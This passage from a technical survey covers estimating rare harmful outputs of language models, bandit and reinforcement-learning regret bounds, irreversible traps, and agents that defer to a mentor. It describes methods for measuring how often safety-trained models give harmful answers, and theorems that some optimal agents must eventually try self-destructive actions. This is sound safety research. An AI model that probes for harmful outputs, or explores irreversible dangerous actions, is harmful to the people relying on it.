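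*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate the probability of an output that is too rare to appear in random samples. In small models, searching for inputs that produce the output and reweighting the results worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal values, and both methods worked better than plain sampling.

More recent work applies the reweighting to answers instead of inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at every step. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

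To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues changed the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one, the estimate is

average of harmful(x) · p(x)/q(x), over samples from the altered model

where harmful(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The results matched those of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. An estimate also applies only to one wording of a request. For one request, a paraphrase raised the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 from 5 in a million million to 1.5 in a thousand.

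Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that additional training had made rare. In one example, they trained the model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand samples typically contained no failure, before or after this training. ALE reverses the change that the training made to the probability of each next token, and continues in that direction until failures are common. In the example, this made 124 of 1,024 samples fail. The method uses these failures to estimate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes as the probabilities are pushed further, then extrapolates back to estimate the real model's failure rate.

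Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000. Each estimate used 1,024 labelled samples and a scan that needed no labels. But reweighting the same samples underestimated one rate by a factor of more than 70, because the amplified model never wrote the failing programs that the real model wrote. The forum post's grain-of-truth assumption rules out this error, whereas Reichherzer and colleagues could detect it only with the direct counts that the method is meant to replace. Extrapolation was accurate in that case but underestimated another rate by a factor of eight.

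Related methods find the rare failures in different ways. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, interpolate between a model and a less safe variant of it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but devote more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem likely to end badly. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. This sum can never exceed the true probability of harm, so it can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

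All of these need someone to decide which requests to test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from requests that are missing from the test. They calculate each test request's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend it to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Their forecasts for the single riskiest request were too low 34 per cent of the time. They did not study users' requests that differ in kind from those in the test.

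*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this method tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. But it can underestimate the risk when the test misses a rare kind of input that often leads to failure. If R harms only patients with the genetic trait, a sample of 900 patients has a 91 per cent chance of including none of them, and the other patients' results would not reveal the danger. Among 90,000 patients, about nine would have the trait.

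The conclusions that a clean record supports also depend on what counts as an attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task in which an AI agent has failed all ten tests of each step. It calculates how many single-step attempts the agent can make while its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1 per cent, with 97.5 per cent confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress after a failure. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests.

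### Unbounded losses and the option to abstain

Liaw and Plaut consider a learner that can't test its actions safely and whose losses can be arbitrarily large. They begin with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action has an unbounded positive reward and the other an unbounded negative one. The learner can only tell them apart by trying one, so it can do no better than guess. Any useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that the learner can consult a mentor, while Liaw and Plaut assume that it can abstain.

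In their model, the learner receives an input x each round, which we can think of as a list of n measurements of a patient. The learner either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a treatment it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The treatment works for a typical patient, represented by the point 0, and the distance ‖x‖ measures how unusual a patient is. The expected reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance between patients, so similar patients have similar expected results.

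Their first theorem concerns learners that always commit in the first round, as UCB1 does when it starts by trying every arm. If the average distance of patients from 0 is infinite, some reward function gives every such learner infinite expected regret. The proof uses the reward 1 − L‖x‖. Suppose half of the patients lie within distance 2, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. From the second band on, each band adds at least 1/2 to the average distance, because the share of patients halves as the distance doubles. There are infinitely many bands, so the average distance is infinite. The loss on any one patient is finite, but the average loss from the first commitment is infinite. A learner that always abstained would lose at most 1 per round. The same argument works if the learner commits with a fixed probability or first waits for a fixed number of rounds.

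The second theorem shows that caution can also fail. Suppose every patient is at distance T from 0, where T is again the number of rounds. The treatment earns either 1 for all of them or 1 − LT for all of them, and the learner has no evidence about which. With L = 1 and a million rounds, a learner that ever commits has an even chance of losing about a million in that round, and one that never commits has an even chance of missing a million in rewards. Both lose about half a million on average, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

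The algorithm therefore commits only within a trusted region, a ball around 0 with radius ln T, and abstains everywhere else. It divides this region into small cells and estimates the average reward in each. If even an optimistic estimate for a cell is negative, it abstains there from then on; otherwise it commits. For a million rounds the radius is about 13.8, so with L = 1 no commitment has an expected loss of more than about 14. The algorithm still harms some patients while it learns, but it limits the expected harm to each.

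If patients arrive independently from a fixed distribution, its expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the random noise in the results. The second term is the cost of abstaining on unusual patients. Both terms grow more slowly than T, but the bound is weak at realistic horizons. Even with only one measurement per patient and L = 1, the first term is about 1.9 million after a million rounds, ignoring constants, while always abstaining costs at most one million. With more measurements, the exponent moves closer to 1.

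The algorithm has to know L, σ and T, and abstaining must always be safe. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that L and σ may be unknown in practice, and that real rewards may change abruptly between similar inputs. The assumption about noise also excludes much of the danger from R. If R's disasters happen to typical patients at random, they count as noise, and Hoeffding's lemma gives a σ of about 5,000, which makes the factor σ² in the regret bound 25 million. The algorithm protects against harm that grows steadily as patients become more unusual, but R could harm a patient at the centre of the trusted region.

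Liaw and Plaut add that any error in their model can be repaired if the horizon is long enough. A loss of one million equals the most a learner could earn in a million rounds, but over a trillion rounds it adds only one millionth to the average loss per round. They suggest studying states that the learner can never leave, where a longer horizon would not repair the error.

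## Fixed environments and long horizons

A long horizon can make up for a large loss, but many runs are short. A learner that chooses between S and W for T rounds has regret of at most 0.5 · T, which is the regret of playing W every time. A regret bound is informative only once T is large enough for the bound to fall below this limit.

### When a bound becomes informative

The theorem by Auer and colleagues limits the expected number of times UCB1 plays W in T rounds to about 32 ln T + 4.3. For 100 rounds the limit is 152, more than the number of rounds, and it drops below T only at about 168 rounds. A run needs about 2,550 rounds before the theorem guarantees that on average no more than one patient in ten gets W.

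If there are K arms and all the worse ones have the same gap Δ, the crossing point is the solution of

T = (K − 1) · ( 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3 )

| Gap | 2 arms | 10 arms | 100 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 168 | 2,263 | 33,400 |
| 0.1 | 7,100 | 81,500 | 1.1 million |
| 0.01 | 1.1 million | 11.7 million | 149 million |

Reducing the gap Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the crossing point by more than 100, because the number of trials needed grows as 1/Δ² and the logarithm grows too. As arms are added, the crossing point grows slightly faster than the number of worse arms.

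A late crossing point can simply mean that the proof is loose, as it is for S and W. When the gap is small, though, no reasonable algorithm can do much better at the start. Garivier and colleagues consider algorithms that, on every problem, play the best arm at least as often as random choice would. For success-or-failure arms, they prove that

E[N(i)] ≥ (T/K) · ( 1 − √( 2T · kl(μ(i), μ_best) ) )

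If the success rates are 0.6 and 0.59, then on average at least about 40 of the first 100 patients get the worse treatment. A second theorem shows that this early phase lengthens with the number of arms. With 100 arms, it lasts for at least 15,000 rounds. During those rounds, the arm with a rate of 0.59 gets either an equal share of the plays or, on average, at least half as many plays as the best arm.

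### The first hundred rounds

Sublinear regret means that the average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, and no finite number of rounds can change that limit. A learner could give W to its first 100 patients and only then start UCB1. This would add 50 to its regret, or 0.00005 per round over a million rounds. Even if it gave W to its first million patients, its regret would still be sublinear, because 500,000 divided by T goes to zero.

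UCB1 also tries W most often in the early rounds. If both averages equal their true means, the indices of S and W are equal when W has had about 14 of the first 100 rounds, 36 of the first 1,000 and 108 of the first million. About one in seven of the first 100 patients therefore gets W, compared with about one in 14,000 after round 1,000. If a hospital has only 100 patients, they all go through the early exploration and there are no later patients to benefit from it.

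### When an arm's quality changes

A longer run also gives the environment more time to change. A drug may stop working, for example, because bacteria have become resistant to it. The natural comparison is then with the best arm at each moment. If μ_t(i) is the mean reward of arm i in round t, the dynamic regret is

DReg(T) = Σ ( max μ_t(i) − μ_t(A(t)) ), summed over rounds 1 to T

where the maximum is over all arms i. In a fixed environment, this equals the cumulative regret.

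Suppose S's success rate falls from 0.6 to 0 after round 500,000, while W's stays at 0.1. UCB1 averages the new failures with all the earlier results, so at round one million S's average is still 0.3, well above W's 0.1. By the same balance of indices, UCB1 gives W to only about 550 of the last 500,000 patients. The others get S, which no longer works, and the dynamic regret is about 50,000. S's average would not fall to W's until about round three million.

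Garivier and Moulines observed this delay in a three-armed simulation in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*. The third arm's success rate rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000, while the best other arm stayed at 0.5. UCB1 noticed the rise quickly because it had rarely tried the third arm, so that arm's confidence interval was still wide. After the fall, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the arm that was now best.

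One remedy is to discard old results. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, computes each average from only the most recent rounds. This limits how long S's past successes can mask its failure, but the learner also loses its earlier results for W and has to try W again in every window. For a million rounds with two changes, their formula gives a window of about 5,260 rounds. With their simulation settings, the indices balance when W gets about 18 plays per window, or about 3,500 in a million rounds, even if nothing ever changes. The formula also requires knowing the number of changes in advance.

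### Less exploration now, more regret after a change

Forgetting doesn't help the learner notice that W has improved if it isn't trying W. Late in a run, UCB1 gives W to only about one patient in 60,000, so an improvement could go unnoticed for tens of thousands of rounds.

Garivier and Moulines prove a lower bound for this case. They start with a fixed environment and divide the run into equal periods. In one of these, chosen at random, they raise the mean of one worse arm to δ above the best mean. Let E be the expectation in the fixed environment and E* the expectation in the changed one, averaged over the choice of period. Their theorem states that for any learner,

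E*[DReg(T)] ≥ C · T / E[Reg(T)]

provided that the learner's expected number of plays of that arm in the fixed environment lies between 64/(9α) and T/(4α). Here α is the KL divergence between the arm's original and improved reward distributions. The theorem gives C as 2δΔ/(3α), where Δ is the arm's original gap, but the steps of the proof yield a factor of only about 8/27 in place of 2/3. The figures below use the smaller factor.

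The less regret a learner has in the fixed environment, the more it must have in the changed one. As in the Lai–Robbins proof, the learner can find out which environment it is in only by playing W. If it seldom plays W, there must be long periods when it hardly plays W at all, and if W improves during one of them, the learner will probably miss it.

Suppose W's success rate rises to 0.9 for one period in a million rounds. A learner that would play W about 110 times in the fixed environment, as UCB1 does, has an expected dynamic regret of at least about 460. For a learner that would play W about 25 times, the Lai–Robbins figure, this lower bound is about 2,020. Cutting the plays from 110 to 25 reduces regret by about 42 if nothing changes, but raises the lower bound by more than 1,500 if W's success rate rises.

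The theorem implies that any algorithm with logarithmic regret in fixed environments can have regret of order T/ln T in a changing one, which is almost linear. By a corollary, no learner can keep both kinds of regret below order √T. This takes only two changes, one when the arm improves and one when it reverts.

### Testing an arm that looked bad

The hospital therefore has to choose between missing changes and regularly giving patients a treatment that looks worse. Suppose it gives W to a fixed fraction r of patients and needs about ten results to notice that W's success rate has risen to 0.9. Over T rounds, tests of an unimproved W cost 0.5 · r · T. The ten results take 10/r rounds, and each round of delay costs 0.3, so the total is about

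0.5 · r · T + 3/r

Over a million rounds, the total regret is smallest when about one patient in 400 gets W. It is then about 2,450, half from the tests and half from the delay. If W never improves, about 2,450 patients get it only as a test.

These tests could also be the first plays to show that an arm has become worse. Even if R hasn't changed, playing it 2,450 times carries about a one-in-five chance of at least one disaster.

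*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) makes such tests part of the algorithm. The learner follows an ordinary bandit algorithm but interrupts it at regular intervals to play every arm once. A statistical test checks each arm's results for a change. If it finds one, the learner discards all its records and starts again, repeating the early exploration.

The right frequency of forced plays normally depends on how many changes there will be. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) removes the need to know that number by making forced plays rarer the longer the learner has gone without detecting a change. Fewer patients then get W during a long stable period, but the learner takes longer to detect a change that follows it.

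Extra structure can make some of these tests unnecessary. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) cites a result that logarithmic bounds are still possible if all arms change at the same time. In that case, S's results can reveal the change. The paper applies a similar idea to automatic controllers, which detect certain changes from the outputs they observe in normal operation. This would work for the hospital only if W never changed without a detectable change in S.

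### Gradual change

Changes can also be small and frequent. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure them by total variation. They take the largest change in any arm's mean from each round to the next and require that these changes add up to no more than a budget V. For success-or-failure rewards and any V between 1/K and T/K, they prove that every learner has a worst-case dynamic regret of at least

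C · (K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

for some constant C > 0. They also give an algorithm that matches this order, apart from a factor logarithmic in K.

With two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, the bound is about 12,600 if we ignore the constant, compared with about 1,400 for √(KT) in a fixed environment. If the means can change by an average of one percentage point per round, V is 10,000 and the bound is about 270,000. When V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the average loss per round no longer tends to zero.

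In each of many short periods, the proof makes one randomly chosen arm slightly better than the others. Its lead is too small to detect within the period, and what the learner observes in one period doesn't help in the next. With V = 1 and a million rounds, the periods last about 10,000 rounds and the lead is about one percentage point. The resulting regret consists of many small losses. The lower bound of Garivier and Moulines is more relevant to severe errors, because it holds even when the arms differ by a large, fixed amount.

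An algorithm called MASTER, from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), achieves the optimal order of dynamic regret without knowing how much the environment will change. But Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, show that its bound becomes informative only after an enormous number of rounds. With the constants and logarithms included, the bound is at least

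24 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln T · √T · (1 + 15 ln T)

For a million rounds, the regret bound is about 1.4 billion, although regret can't exceed a million when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound stays above the maximum possible regret until the horizon T passes 400 trillion rounds. MASTER's tests can't detect any change unless the horizon is at least 1.24 billion rounds. In simulations by Gerogiannis and colleagues, methods based on standard change detection consistently did better than MASTER.

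### The best fixed arm in hindsight

Some bandit guarantees don't assume a fixed environment. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) covers rewards that follow no statistical law. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi illustrate this adversarial bandit with a rigged casino, whose owner sets each machine's payout between 0 and 1 in every round. The learner has to randomise its choices, since otherwise the owner could predict them and make the chosen machine pay nothing. Algorithms such as Exp3 still keep regret near order √(KT) for K machines and T rounds.

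This is possible because the guarantee uses a weaker comparison. If g_t(i) is the reward of arm i in round t, the static regret is

SReg(T) = max Σ g_t(i) − Σ g_t(A(t))

where the maximum is over the arms and both sums run over all rounds. The learner competes with the single arm that would have earned the most if played throughout, and that arm may have done great harm in some rounds.

Suppose a cure counts as 1, no effect as 0.5 and serious harm as 0. One treatment cures each of the first 600,000 patients, then seriously harms each of the remaining 400,000 because of a manufacturing fault. The only alternative has no effect on anyone. The first treatment earns 600,000 and the second 500,000, so the first is the best fixed arm. A learner that always uses it harms 400,000 patients, yet its static regret is zero and its dynamic regret is 200,000. Exp3 might switch treatments after the fault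 appears, but its guarantee doesn't require it to. Besbes and colleagues note that the difference between static and dynamic regret can grow in proportion to T.

The static comparison is also hard to interpret if the learner's earlier choices affect later rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the rewards might have been different if the learner had played one arm throughout. If bacteria become resistant to a drug because the hospital uses it, the drug's recorded results don't show how well it would have worked if the hospital had always used it.

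Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, ask whether one algorithm can do well on both static and dynamic regret. If the rewards change m − 1 times over T rounds and the number of arms is fixed, the best possible static regret is of order √T and the best possible dynamic regret is of order √(mT). They prove that if an adversary reacts to the learner, an algorithm with static regret of order √T must have dynamic regret of at least order m√T on some problems. For a million rounds and m = 100, that is 100,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. In their proof, the adversary improves an arm when the learner is unlikely to be trying it, then makes it bad again as soon as the learner notices.

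If the adversary must fix all the rewards in advance, an improved arm can stay good after the learner finds it. The learner then does better than the best fixed arm for a while, which offsets the reward lost to testing. Qian and Wei use this to achieve both optimal orders, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm must be given m, and the results must be free of noise, so that one trial shows an arm's current quality. Whether one patient recovers would not show W's current success rate.

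## Actions that cannot be undone

In a stochastic bandit, no action has lasting consequences. Even after arm R causes a disaster, the learner has the same three arms in the next round, with the same mean rewards.

A Markov decision process can describe such consequences, because each action can move the learner to a new state. Some of these moves may be irreversible, but most regret theorems assume that none are.

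### A way back from every state

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard it is to get around in such a process by its diameter:

D = max over pairs of states s, s′ of the smallest expected number of steps from s to s′

where "smallest" means under the policy that gets there fastest. Their algorithm UCRL2 is optimistic in the same way as UCB1. It keeps a set of processes that are consistent with the results so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps is at most

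34 · D · S · √( A · T · ln(T/δ) )

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The diameter appears because a bad action can take the learner to a poor part of the process, and it may then need up to D steps to return.

With 10 states, 2 actions, δ = 0.05 and a diameter of 20, this bound falls below T, the most any learner can lose, only after about 2.3 billion steps. With a diameter of 2,000, it takes about 32 trillion steps. If an action leads to a state with no way back, D is infinite and the bound never becomes informative. A better proof would not remove the problem, because Jaksch and colleagues also show that every algorithm has regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) on some process once T is large enough. They conclude that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds.

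A one-way move does no harm in itself. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) gives an example with two states in which the learner can move from the worse state to the better one but never back. The diameter is infinite, yet the learner loses nothing by making the move. The paper's regret bound uses a smaller quantity than the diameter and allows for states that the learner will leave for good whatever it does. But the bound still requires that the best long-run average reward stay within reach, and the paper states that no regret guarantee is possible for Markov decision processes in general.

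### Starting again after each episode

The other common assumption is that the learner acts in episodes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two versions. In one, the process returns to its starting state after each episode. In the other it doesn't, but theorists compare the learner's performance in each episode only with the best it could still have achieved, given everything before. If a hospital loses its licence in the third episode, no policy could treat anyone in the fourth, so later episodes add no regret.

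Without resets, small risks accumulate. If the learner enters a state it can't leave with probability ε(t) in step t, the chance that it is still free after T steps is

(1 − ε(1)) · (1 − ε(2)) · … · (1 − ε(T))

With a constant risk of one in 10,000 per step, half of all learners are stuck after about 6,900 steps. With a reset every 100 steps, a learner gets stuck in about one episode in a hundred, and only until the next reset. Without resets, the probability of never getting stuck stays above zero only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Nothing guarantees this for a learner that never stops trying W. If each play of W had one chance in 100 of closing the hospital permanently, UCB, which plays W about 110 times in a million rounds, would close it in about two runs out of three.

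*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested in simulation how much robots depend on resets. A robot arm learned to move objects around a table, and any object that fell off was out of its reach. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with a lost object rose from 10 to 95 per cent as the target positions moved closer to the edge. With resets, it stayed at zero. When a shelf within the arm's reach was added just below the edge, objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended stuck. The failures therefore came from the arm's inability to retrieve fallen objects, not from the difficulty of the task. In a simpler navigation problem, methods designed for safety or for learning without resets also got stuck. One method that plans with a learned model of the world eventually found a safe route, but got stuck while it was still exploring.

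### Two doors

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to the horizon. For example, suppose a learner chooses between a left door and a right door in each round. The safe door gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same two doors. The other leads to a room with no exit, where the reward is always 0. The left door is safe in one possible world and the right door is safe in the other, and the learner has no evidence about which world it is in.

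Suppose the learner goes left in the first round with probability p. Over T rounds, its expected regret is at least

(1 − p) · T if the left door is safe, and p · T if the right door is safe

These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. For a million rounds that is 500,000, and doubling the horizon doubles it. If the doors were ordinary bandit arms that always paid 1 and 0, the learner could choose wrong once, switch, and have a total regret of 1. The rewards are the same in both cases, but only the bandit learner gets a second choice. Liaw and Plaut point out that optimism relies on later gains to offset early mistakes.

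Adding an option to wait, with a reward of 0.5 per round, doesn't help. Waiting provides no evidence about the doors, so the learner still loses T/2 on average over the two worlds.

### Agents that try everything

The learner with two doors could survive by luck, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a certain kind of agent cannot do so forever. This agent has to do well in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired precision. These include worlds that change over time and worlds in which no situation recurs.

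Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π after a history h, written V(π, h), is the expected weighted average of its future rewards, with less weight on more distant ones. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

V*(h_t) − V(π, h_t) → 0 as t grows

where h_t is the history up to round t. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over the first t rounds goes to zero.

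On S and W alone, Thompson sampling meets the strong condition, since its chance of picking W falls roughly as 1/t. UCB meets only the weak condition. The share of rounds in which it plays W shrinks to zero, but each time it is about to play W, its value is below the best value by at least the same fixed amount. Neither algorithm would meet these conditions in every computable environment.

The theorem also assumes "No Heaven" in the real environment, meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. This allows the agent to receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but not to get close to the maximum nearly all the time.

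Under these conditions, a strongly optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. More exactly, for any computable policy, any number of steps m, and any situation that keeps recurring and that a program can recognise, the agent will with probability 1 follow that policy for m steps from that situation infinitely many times.

To see why, suppose a hospital's agent gives W on a Monday 50 times and never again. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the 51st trial, after which every reward is the maximum. This environment is also computable. Since the agent never makes the 51st trial, it gets the same results in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, giving W once more on any later Monday would have a value of 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin because the real world has no heaven. The agent is therefore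 not asymptotically optimal in the second environment. For longer sequences of actions, Cohen and colleagues apply the argument one step at a time.

In the Lai–Robbins proof, each trial of W makes the imagined problem less plausible. Here the agent gets no evidence against the imagined environment, because that environment differs from the real one only after an action the agent hasn't taken yet.

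In the rest of the proof, an event counts as accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and a fixed policy, started from that situation, would cause the event within k steps with probability at least ε. The agent follows that policy from that situation infinitely often. The chance that n separate attempts all fail to cause the event is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, but only for situations that make up a lasting share of all rounds.

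The event can be the agent's own destruction. If the agent survives, its destruction must have become inaccessible, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". They reason that a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself, so an agent with none left must have lost much of its power.

### Optimal inside a trap

Once the learner has gone through the wrong door, every policy available to it has value 0, including its own. It therefore counts as asymptotically optimal from the second round on, although its regret is T. Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best it can still do, whereas regret compares it with the best it could have done from the start. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because meeting even this lenient standard leads to destruction or incapacity.

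Other guarantees use the same comparison. *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* suggests that if a wrong action takes the learner to a part of the process that it can't leave, it "seems fair" to compare the learner only with what it can reach from there. In Strehl, Li and Littman's mistake bound for R-MAX, the comparison also starts from the learner's current state. A learner in a trap therefore makes no further mistakes, which helps to explain why the bound needs no assumption about the diameter.

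### Which premises a real agent meets

The premise about every computable environment is the easiest to give up. The environment in which the 51st trial on a Monday leads to heaven is computable, but a sensible agent would consider it very unlikely. An agent with a prior, which assigns initial probabilities to the environments it might be in, can weigh the chance of such a heaven against the danger of looking for it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

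Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The prior probability is one half that it gives 0 forever and one quarter that it gives 1 from the start. If rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed trial in round 100, the probability that it gives 0 forever is 102/103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does best to stop trying it. If the action starts to give 1 in round 500, the agent will never find out and will receive half the reward it could from then on.

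A prior doesn't remove the danger of traps either. A learner that is 99 per cent sure that the left door is safe should go left, and if its prior is accurate, its expected regret is T/100, which still grows in proportion to T. No learner with the same information can do better. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* therefore discusses Bayes-optimality, the highest expected reward under a given prior, as an alternative to vanishing regret, because it remains well defined when there are traps. However, it may be too hard to compute. A fast algorithm can approach it as the horizon grows if there are no traps, but with traps even this is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

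The No Heaven assumption is more robust. It holds whenever an agent cannot keep its rewards near the maximum forever. Designers could deliberately violate it by promising an agent near-maximal rewards forever, and the agent could then stop exploring. However, Cohen and colleagues report that the three most interesting asymptotically optimal agents they know of try everything even when the assumption fails.

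"Incapacitated" is an interpretation, not part of the theorem. A hospital that locks away a lethal drug has made one kind of disaster inaccessible but can still treat patients. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, under some definitions of destruction, the event could become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with incapacity.

The theorem in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also gives no time limit. It shows that the agent's shortfall eventually stays within any chosen tolerance, under an assumption about the agent's prior. The agent acts at random in a fixed share of rounds. With two actions and a share of 1 per cent, its chance of making five particular moves in a row is at least 0.005⁵, or about three in a trillion. If the opportunity keeps recurring, the agent is certain to make those moves eventually, but this could take longer than anyone will run it. A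 deterministic schedule couldn't replace the random moves, because no deterministic agent achieves a tolerance below 1/4, according to a proof that Kim and Lee cite.

### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In each round, Mentee either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. It starts with a prior over environments and another over what the mentor might do. The more it expects watching the mentor to change its beliefs, the more often it defers.

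The guarantees for Mentee assume that the real environment and the mentor's real policy both have positive prior probability, that the priors contain only a finite amount of uncertainty, and that the agent's planning horizon doesn't grow without limit. Then, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's policy. The chance of deferring goes to zero because there is only a finite amount to learn, and if Mentee kept deferring at a fixed rate, it would keep gaining information forever.

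In the experiment, the agents moved around a grid of 100 cells. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 in every later round. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. Real mentors seldom know where all the traps are, so the experiment tested the method under favourable conditions.

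Mentee's guarantee can hold even when Mentee is in a trap, because it compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current position, where the mentor would be trapped too. Cohen and colleagues state that only Mentee's exploration is safe, if the mentor is, and that Mentee could still destroy itself with an action it wrongly believes to be good.

### Delegation with a regret bound

Kosoy's method compares the learner with the best policy from the start, so the loss from falling into a trap counts in full toward regret. In any round, the learner can delegate to an advisor and observe what it does. The advisor must never take an action that reduces what is achievable in the long run, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε. It may otherwise perform poorly. In a bandit problem, where no action is a trap, an advisor that picks arms at random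 would qualify.

The learner begins with N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which must be true, and discards those whose probability becomes too small. It periodically draws a hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis allows the advisor to take that action. If one doesn't, the action might lead to a trap, so the learner delegates to the advisor.

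In the two-door example, each door is a trap under one of the hypotheses, so the learner delegates the first round to the advisor, and the advisor goes left. An advisor that avoids traps would never go left if the right door were the safe one, so the learner rules out that hypothesis and goes left by itself from then on. The learner avoids a regret of T/2 by delegating once.

Let T now be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor of γ, and A the number of actions. For large enough T, the average regret per round is at most

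C · ( N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (1 + v) / T )^(1/4)

where C is a constant and v measures how much a mistake that isn't fatal can cost. Total regret grows like T^(3/4), and except with a small probability the number of delegations grows only like T^(1/4). At a million rounds, these powers are about 32,000 and 32. The number of hypotheses matters far more than these figures suggest. If we ignore C and set v to 0, ε to 0.1 and A to 2, the bound becomes informative after about 530 rounds with two hypotheses, but only after about 28 million with ten.

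Both methods depend on someone who already avoids the traps. Cohen and colleagues argue that avoiding traps can be easier than recognising them, since a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. The argument is weaker once the learner has itself created an unfamiliar situation. For example, an advisor who would never have started building a reactor may not know which actions are safe when the learner delegates to them halfway through construction. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's learner also relies on a mentor, though it needs no Bayesian prior.

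### Catastrophes that threaten at a steady rate

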